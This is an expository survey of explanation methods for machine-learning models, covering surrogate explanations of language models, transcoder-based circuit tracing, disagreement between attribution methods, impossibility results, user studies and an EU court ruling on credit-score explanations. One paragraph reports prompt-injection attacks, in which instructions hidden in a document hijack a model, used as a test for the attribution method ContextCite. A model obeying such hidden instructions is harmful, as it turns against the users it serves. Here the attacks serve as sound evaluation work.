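Models that take pictures as well as text sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Allouche and Keshet found that the picture often received little relevance when this happened, and that changing the balance of relevance changed the answers. Their method is called LIME, but is unrelated to the local surrogate method of the same name. Before the model produces each token, LIME slightly adjusts the keys and values so that the picture receives more relevance, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original prediction. It discards these adjustments before the next token.

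With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. In a captioning test, the share of sentences naming an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present (72%, down from 75.2%). With the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this share fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, and the model mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present.

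These gains show that optimising relevance is useful. They are weaker evidence that relevance correctly measures how much the model relies on the picture, because the adjustments affect keys and values in every layer and could reduce errors in some other way.

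## How are surrogate models used to explain large language models?

Layer-wise relevance propagation requires a language model's weights, but many users can only send the model prompts. They can still fit a surrogate that predicts how the model's answer would change if they removed parts of the prompt. Researchers who have the weights also replace components inside the model with surrogates that are easier to interpret.

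### Which sentences led to the answer?

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain answers that a model bases on documents in its prompt. Their method, ContextCite, works as follows:

1. Generate an answer from the full documents, and keep that answer fixed.
2. Make altered copies of the documents, dropping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, have the model compute the probability p of the original answer, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). Unlike a probability, this number has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear model.
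4. Use Lasso regression to predict that number from which sentences are present.

Each sentence's weight in the regression is its score. This is close to LIME with a kernel that treats all copies alike, so a copy missing half its sentences counts as much as a copy missing only one. The surrogate is local because it covers only one prompt and one answer, but it has to fit every possible deletion.

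ContextCite needs 32 to 256 calls to the model per answer. In one example, 32 calls were enough for 98 sentences. This is possible because most answers depend on only a few sentences, and Lasso sets the weights of the others to zero. An ordinary regression could not find 98 weights from 32 observations. In theory, the number of calls grows in proportion to k·log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that affect the answer.

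To measure fidelity, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made new random copies, added up the scores of the sentences in each, and checked how closely these totals ranked the copies in the same order as the model's actual probabilities. The rank correlations were high on question answering and news summaries. Even with 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and removing one sentence at a time. The correlations were lower when the parts were words instead of sentences, perhaps because words depend on each other more. Rank correlation is also a fairly lenient measure, since a surrogate can rank the deletions correctly and still be wrong about the size of their effects.

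ContextCite is meant to find the sentences that caused a model's answer, whether or not they support it. If the model misinterpreted a sentence, that sentence should get a high score. If the model learned the answer in training, a sentence that states it may get a score near zero. Instructions hidden in a document are a good test because the investigator knows the cause. ContextCite ranked the hidden instructions first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% and 85% of cases in two sets of about twenty attacks each. In one apparent failure, the top sentence described a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise that article even without the hidden instructions, so the sentence was probably the real cause.

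Linear surrogates are less accurate when information is repeated. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the model's score for the answer is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The best linear surrogate gives each sentence a weight of 0.5, so it predicts that removing one will lower the score by 0.5, when the score would not change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also warn about answers such as "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second statement may get no source because the model derived it from the first. They suggest setting aside a few altered copies of the prompt to check the surrogate before trusting it, which is sensible because it tests fidelity on the prompt being explained.

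Explaining each prompt can also take less computation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fit one coefficient per attention head, using deletions from a set of training prompts. For a new prompt, their method, AT2, adds up the attention each sentence receives, weighted by those coefficients, and needs no further deletions. It performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every prompt. However, it requires the model's attention weights, so it isn't model-agnostic.

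### Adding interactions

"Her acting never fails to impress" is positive because of "never" and "fails" together. A linear surrogate has to give each word its own score. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, fit a surrogate that can also score groups of words:

f(S) = Σ_T F(T)·(−1)^|S∩T|

S is the set of parts left in the prompt, T is any group of parts, and F(T) is the coefficient for that group. The factor (−1)^|S∩T| is 1 if an even number of the group's members are present and −1 if an odd number are. XOR, which no additive surrogate can represent, needs only two coefficients here:

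f = 0.5 − 0.5·(−1)^(x1 + x2)

An input with n parts has 2^n possible groups of parts, each with a coefficient, so SPEX relies on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero. It chooses its deletions so that the coefficients fall into bins, and it can measure only the total in each bin. If a bin contains just one large coefficient, further planned deletions flip that coefficient's sign in a pattern that reveals which parts belong to the group. SPEX decodes this pattern using methods from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy lines.

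The table compares SPEX with LIME at the same number of calls. R² measures how well each surrogate predicted the model's output on new random deletions. The HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and the DROP questions require steps such as counting or adding.

| Input | Calls to the model | LIME: R² | SPEX: R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 16,128–21,504 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
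| Film reviews, 512–1,013 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 16,128–21,504 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The results on the shortest inputs are less impressive than they look because an input with 14 parts has only 16,384 possible combinations of deletions, few enough to try them all. On the longest HotpotQA prompts, SPEX improved on LIME by 0.10 but left more than a third of the variation unexplained.

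*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls by using a pattern in the coefficients. When a group had one of the largest coefficients, the smaller groups made by dropping one member usually did too (over 80% of the time in the two test tasks). Boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX trains boosted trees on the model's responses to random deletions, converts the trees into coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fidelity. This amounts to distilling the model into trees and then simplifying the trees into a formula.

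ProxySPEX used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) calls, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for n = 100 sentences. On film reviews and captioned images, it matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the calls. Averaged over four datasets, its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than a Lasso surrogate's. But Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do poorly when a larger group of inputs has a nonzero coefficient and the smaller groups within it do not. In XOR, for example, the pair has a coefficient of −0.5 and each single input has a coefficient of 0.

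It is less clear whether the groups describe the model's reasoning. Kang and colleagues found that the top groups for HotpotQA overlapped with the sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human labels are a flat list, whereas SPEX outputs a set of interactions. The comparison therefore cannot confirm the interactions, and it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

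One of Kang and colleagues' case studies comes closer to a test of faithfulness. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which mentioned that the person at the lever had not stretched. Deleting that sentence confirmed that it had lowered accuracy, which then rose, though only to 20.8%.

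### Replacing a layer with a readable imitation

Like LIME, SPEX cannot distinguish network A from network B on the binary inputs. Researchers have to examine a model's internals to learn how it computes its answer.

The feed-forward layers of a transformer are a major obstacle. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain, a pattern that people can recognise is typically spread over a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear function. A *transcoder* is a student model with one such layer as its teacher. It takes the layer's input x and learns to reproduce the layer's output y:

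a = σ(W_in·x)

ŷ = W_out·a

Here σ sets any value below a threshold to 0. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y, plus a penalty for active units. The transcoder has many more units than the original layer has neurons, but the penalty keeps almost all of them at 0 for any one token. Researchers call these units features, although they are not inputs, and name each one by reading the texts that activate it most.

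*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

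### The replacement model and its attribution graph

Replacing all the feed-forward layers with these features gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a surrogate whose top prediction differs half the time is a poor guide to the original. Errors also accumulate across layers, because small errors in one layer give later features inputs unlike those they were trained on.

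Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values it used. At every layer and token, they also add an *error term*, the difference between the original layer's output and the features' output. The local replacement model then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

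The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold. Before the threshold, a feature's total is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model:

contribution of s to t = a_s·w_st

where a_s is the activation of feature s and w_st is the combined weight of all the direct paths from s to t. An *attribution graph* draws each contribution as an arrow. The arrows start from tokens, features or error terms, and end at features or possible next tokens.

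The procedure combines ideas from all three families of techniques:

| Step | Closest technique |
|---|---|
| Train features to imitate feed-forward layers on a large body of text | Distillation |
| Fix attention and normalisation, and add error terms, for one prompt | Local surrogate |
| Multiply activations by weights to get contributions | LRP with constant attention weights |

The local replacement model only partly resembles a local surrogate. LIME fits its surrogate to altered copies of the input, so the quality of the fit gives some evidence about nearby inputs. The local replacement model is built to match the original at a single prompt, and its behaviour on nearby prompts still has to be tested. The last step differs from LRP because it keeps the contributions to every intermediate feature, whereas LRP distributes one output score.

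A full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts with little influence on the output. To measure influence, they take the absolute value of each contribution, scale the contributions entering each node so that they add up to 1, and sum over all the paths to the output. With the default settings, this removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

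### Testing the graphs on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis because the replacement model may work differently from the original. They change the activity of some features, insert the resulting change into the original model, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one set of paths that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last digit but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the separation between the paths. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact wrong answers. The 98 could suggest that the model added 9 to 9, which gives a last digit of 8, but reversing the features for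 the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

In broader measurements, they found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. In a separate test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical). The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the changes became especially unreliable.

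These are good tests of individual links, but in the experiments on particular prompts, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed, so a change could not alter where the model attended. They also chose the range of layers in which each intervention had the largest effect on the output, so the effect sizes are not typical.

In a review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, Ameisen and other researchers call the available tools imperfect but sufficient for many important questions. That seems fair for questions about whether a particular path contributes to an answer, but it is harder to use a graph to show that nothing else does.

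### What does an exact match show?

Any replacement can match the original exactly if the error term makes up the difference. Suppose network A replaces network B. At (2, 1), B returns −1 and A returns 1, so adding an error term of −2 to A's output gives −1.

Now raise x1 from 2 to 2.1 and keep the error term fixed:

| Model | Output at (2, 1) | Output at (2.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Network B | −1 | −1.1 |
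| Network A with an error term of −2 | −1 | −0.9 |

The corrected replacement model predicts that the output will rise, but the original model's output falls. The match at (2, 1) shows only that one output was correctly subtracted from the other. Ameisen and colleagues likewise state that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism, so their interventions matter more than the match.

Error terms keep the later features working with the original model's real activations and show where the features fall short. But an error term has no incoming arrows, so the graph cannot show which words or earlier features produced it. In a representative graph from the 10-million-feature transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the remaining 39% began in error terms. Those terms may contain a mixture of small inaccuracies, or a whole step of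 the computation for which the transcoder has no feature.

As in LRP, holding attention fixed leaves out how words affect where the model attends. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", its graph showed almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly by directing attention.

Making the graph easier to read can also remove steps that the model actually takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders replaced this chain with features in the first layer. If the original model does use the chain, the shorter explanation is unfaithful in that respect.

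### Circuits without a replacement

One way to avoid error terms is to use the model's own neurons. Many researchers had assumed that neurons were too entangled, and that an explanation would need far more neurons than learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, using a task in which the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "The parents are".

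Arora and colleagues scored each neuron with RelP, the LRP-based estimate of patching effects, and selected the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then set all the other feed-forward neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

share preserved = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m is the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and m_none is the value of m with every neuron set to its average. If m is 4 in the full model and 3.8 with the circuit alone, and m_none is 0, the share is 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, disabling only the circuit, which should remove the preference for the right form.

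About 200 neurons were enough for close to perfect results on both tests, roughly the same as the number of features needed in a sparse autoencoder circuit. (A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder but reproduces activations at a single point instead of imitating a layer.) Arora and colleagues achieved this by using the neurons' activations before the layer mixes them into its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs, and by replacing Integrated Gradients with RelP.

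This is stronger evidence than an exact match with error terms, because the final tests used the original model and new sentences. But the sentences followed four simple templates, and attention still operated around the chosen neurons. A small circuit is also not necessarily easy to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that automated interpretability ratings were considerably higher for transcoder features than for neurons. However, in a second case study, on naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to its state. Altering those neurons changed the model's answer.

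Linear scores can still pick the wrong neurons. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) wanted to make Llama 3.2 3B perform a task, such as translating English words into French, without examples. They used LRP-modified gradients to choose the 16 attention-head neurons that should help most. When they changed some of these neurons directly, several made the correct answer less likely. For pairs of neurons, the best change to one depended on the change to the other, much as one word's effect can depend on another in SPEX.

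Ernst and colleagues therefore repeatedly recalculated the effects while adjusting the neurons together. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing fewer than 0.1% of the attention-head neurons was typically enough to produce the desired behaviour. For example, changing those neurons can make the model translate, but the model may rely on others when it learns to translate from examples in its prompt.

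## Do different explanations agree, and do they help people?

For network A at (1, 0), the gradient gives the two inputs scores of 1 and −1, LRP's basic rule gives 1 and 0, and KernelSHAP with a baseline of (0, 1) gives 0 for both. All three are correct calculations about the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

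Nearly all the interviewees accepted that two methods would give different numbers, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They objected when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

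### How much do the methods disagree?

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose one method scores a loan applicant's income +5, age −3 and debt −2, and another scores income +4, debt −3 and age +1. The measures rank features by the size of the score, ignoring its sign:

| Measure | What it reports | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
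| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

The measures were applied to LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The data were COMPAS records of 4,937 defendants, 1,000 German loan applications, news texts and photographs.

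On the COMPAS records, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The pattern was similar on the loan applications. On the news texts, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Two random orders would score about 0.02, since the texts averaged about 44 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 over image patches, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over single pixels.

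Feature agreement was somewhat higher on the COMPAS records, partly because the data have only seven features and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71.

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations of a COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide because a faithful explanation of a faulty model ought to look wrong. Among the 14 who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven relied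 on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring something, such as fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give similar explanations of it, and lets the developer control how much they differ. This changes the model, so it can't help with a network already in use. Two methods can also give similar explanations that are both misleading.

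### Why they disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all do a version of what LIME does. Each picks the linear model g that minimises

average over altered copies of the input of loss(f, g)

where f is the network. The methods differ in which copies they use and in what g has to match:

| Method | Altered copies | g has to match |
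|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies like the original | Outputs |
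| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero at a time | Changes in output |

Network B at (2, 1) shows how this works for Integrated Gradients. As the scaling factor goes from 0 to 1, the slope for x1, multiplied by x1's value of 2, is 2 for the first third of the path and −2 for the rest. The constant that fits these values with the smallest average squared error is their mean over the path, −0.67, which is the Integrated Gradients score. Gradient times input uses only the slope at the end of the path and gives −2.

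The methods in each pair that agreed in the COMPAS tests use similar copies of the model and match the same quantity. Methods from different pairs can disagree even about a linear model. If a model multiplies income by 2 and the applicant's income is 50, the gradient is 2, which is the effect of one extra unit of income. Gradient times input is 100, which is how much the applicant's income adds compared with an income of zero. Neither is wrong, but ranking features by one can give quite a different order from ranking them by the other.

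Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the worst-case error of the best linear model over all inputs. For example, the explanation x1 − x2 matches network A exactly wherever x1 is at least as large as x2, but at (0, 1) it returns −1 where A returns 1, an error of 2. Every linear model is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of the four binary inputs. The proof works by constructing a neighbourhood that contains the explanation's worst input, which the user may not care about. Still, the theorem implies that it makes little sense to ask for the best explanation without specifying which inputs it should cover.

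The ranking of explanation methods also depends on how they are tested. Using a network that predicts life expectancy, Han and colleagues altered the features each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. When they set those features to zero, the output changed least for LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. When they added noise instead, it changed least for the gradient and SmoothGrad. Deletion tests therefore favour methods built around deletion, which is a reason for caution about the rankings they have produced for relevance maps.

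Han and colleagues exclude LRP from their account because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This reason holds for the gamma and alpha-beta rules but not for the basic rule. In a ReLU network, the basic rule equals gradient times input, so the two share a place in the table.

### When a score is no better than a guess

A method might be unreliable far from the input and still be right close to it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods offers no such guarantee. Their theorem has four premises:

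- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
- *A distant baseline*: some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- *A rich class of models*: the class includes models that behave in any given way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

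A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Function | Behaviour near 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x | Rises | 1 |
| 1.25·x up to 0.8, then constant at 1 | Flat | 1 |
| 1.5·x up to 0.8, then 2 − x | Falls | 1 |

Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether raising the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The example extends by linearity to models with many inputs, because one can add up functions like these.

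The formal result concerns any test that decides between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the score alone. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects the behaviour when the behaviour is present, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the behaviour as absent, each taken for the worst model in the class. The theorem is

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

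and tossing a coin already achieves 1.

The theorem concerns the worst model, so the scores aren't necessarily always wrong, and training might seldom produce the functions on which they fail. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score contradicts the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output varied more with that feature than with 80% of the others. On the tabular data, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

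Every method performed close to random guessing on images. This is limited evidence against the methods, because the features were single pixels and people mostly use relevance maps to find regions.

KernelSHAP in its usual marginal form and Integrated Gradients meet the theorem's conditions on the method. LIME and the gradient do not, because their scores need not add up to any particular total. The theorem does not apply to Anchors, LORE and distilled trees, because they return rules.

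Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss LRP. Its conservation property resembles completeness, but whether it has the same weakness depends on the network's biases and how LRP handles them. A ReLU network can compute the falling function in the table as 1.5·ReLU(x) − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.8). At x = 1, the basic rule gives the input −1 and the bias +2, so the input's score is negative, matching the function's downward slope. If the bias's share is reassigned to the input, the input gets 1, the same score as for the rising function. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule is complete for a baseline of zero, but such a network can't bend between 0 and 1, so it isn't rich enough for the theorem to apply.

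The way out that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model directly. For network A at (1, 0), KernelSHAP with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x2 a score of 0, but one query at (1, 1) shows that raising x2 to 1 would turn the output to 0. To find out whether a feature matters anywhere within a distance δ, one can try n random values. If the output can change by at most L per unit, and a change of ε is large enough to matter, the chance of detecting it is at least

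1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

When 2ε/(L·δ) is 0.1, 22 queries give a 90% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In one example, with ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 queries are enough for a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms.

Later theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a user learns about a model from an explanation beyond what the prediction already shows. With weak or no assumptions about the model, common local explanations add nothing. They become informative if the user already knows that the model is simple or robust, but people mostly want explanations for models that are neither.

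*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and retraining changes which one the model relies on. The ranking must then change with the model, be wrong about one of the models, or leave the two features unordered.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

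A theorem about worst cases can't show whether explanations are useful in practice. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted a network's outputs, first without explanations and then with them. In the *forward* test, they studied examples with explanations, then predicted the outputs for new inputs. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input, the network's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input.

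The design avoids several problems that could distort the results. Students never saw explanations for the inputs on which they had to predict the network's output. The network was right and wrong equally often, so students could not succeed just by working out the correct answer. They also had to answer every question, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier test of anchors let students skip cases, which favours narrow rules.

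Besides LIME and Anchors, the study included a *prototype* model, which classifies an input by its most similar stored example, and a *decision boundary* method, which shows a series of edits that flips the prediction. A composite explanation combined all four. The text task used film reviews, and the tabular task used records of people's income. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, and its last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

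| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032), are statistically significant. The LIME result supports local surrogates, and 11 points is a useful gain, although the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to pass the 5% threshold by chance. The prototype result has little bearing on post hoc explanation, because the prototype model makes its own predictions rather than explaining another network's.

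A local rule may not show how a network will respond to inputs the rule doesn't cover. In one failure, the network rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review used "teary" instead, and the network's answer changed to negative. The rule no longer applied, so the students couldn't use it to predict the new answer.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether students answered correctly. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking users whether they like an explanation may therefore reveal very little about whether it helps them.

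### Can people find a fault that nobody has told them about?

Students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky classifier noticed the snow, and relevance maps led researchers to the copyright tag on horse photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such successes are typical. They trained networks to rely on an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared them with networks that did not.

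In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, assessed classifiers of dog breeds. Some knew which kinds of cue to look for and others did not. They said how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). SmoothGrad showed them a map. TCAV reported how much the prediction depended on a named concept, such as stripes. A third method listed the most influential training images. These are the median answers:

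| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Among people without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 for the faulty model and left it at 4 for the sound one. This is a small effect in the right direction, but a neutral rating of 3 is too weak a basis for a hospital to withdraw a model.

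The maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues pasted the tag onto pictures and compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the network that ignored it, so someone looking at them could easily have concluded that the wrong network used the tag.

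These results are compatible with the horse case, where the researchers had maps of photographs that contained a visible tag. A blurred background is much harder to recognise in a map, and a map of an image without the cue can't show it. The study also did not test LIME or LRP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

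### What can a person affected by a decision demand?

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit as too poor. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found Dun & Bradstreet in breach of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, because it had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

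The EU's highest court ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. The customer is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises the judgment as requiring the company to describe the "procedure and principles" so that she can tell which of her personal data it used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* distinguishes the duty to explain from disclosing the algorithm itself.

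The ruling builds on a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that under that judgment a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that rule, Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that it had only supplied a number and the phone company had made the decision.

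A list of Shapley values would show the customer which data counted, but it would be weak grounds for challenging the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that a score of zero for income does not mean a higher income would have made no difference. A counterfactual such as "with an income of 900 you would have been accepted" is easier to contest, because anyone with access to the system can run the changed case. This check is necessary because LORE's advice often failed to reverse the decision.

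Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that conflicting interests are a deeper problem. When a developer debugs a model, or a company builds a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most informative explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't use against it. The bank usually produces the explanation itself, and the methods give it plenty of choice in how to do so.

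Disagreement between methods is a nuisance for a data scientist, but it lets a bank choose which explanation to report. For network A at (1, 0), changing only the baseline can move KernelSHAP's scores for x1 and x2 from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0 and 0, and all of these are correct Shapley values. If a bank preferred not to discuss x2, it could choose (0, 0) as the baseline and truthfully report that x2 had a score of 0.

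Bordt and colleagues doubt that checking the explanations would solve this. An examiner can usually test only whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and an examiner who can query the model would do better to test its decisions directly. A regulator could remove some of the bank's freedom by requiring a particular method and baseline, but the bank would still choose how to train the model. They conclude that if society is unwilling to leave the bank any discretion, the only solution is to forbid the black box and require a readable or otherwise constrained model. Rudin reaches much the same conclusion for high-stakes decisions, but Bordt and colleagues' argument would hold even if post hoc explanations were far more accurate, because it rests on who chooses them.
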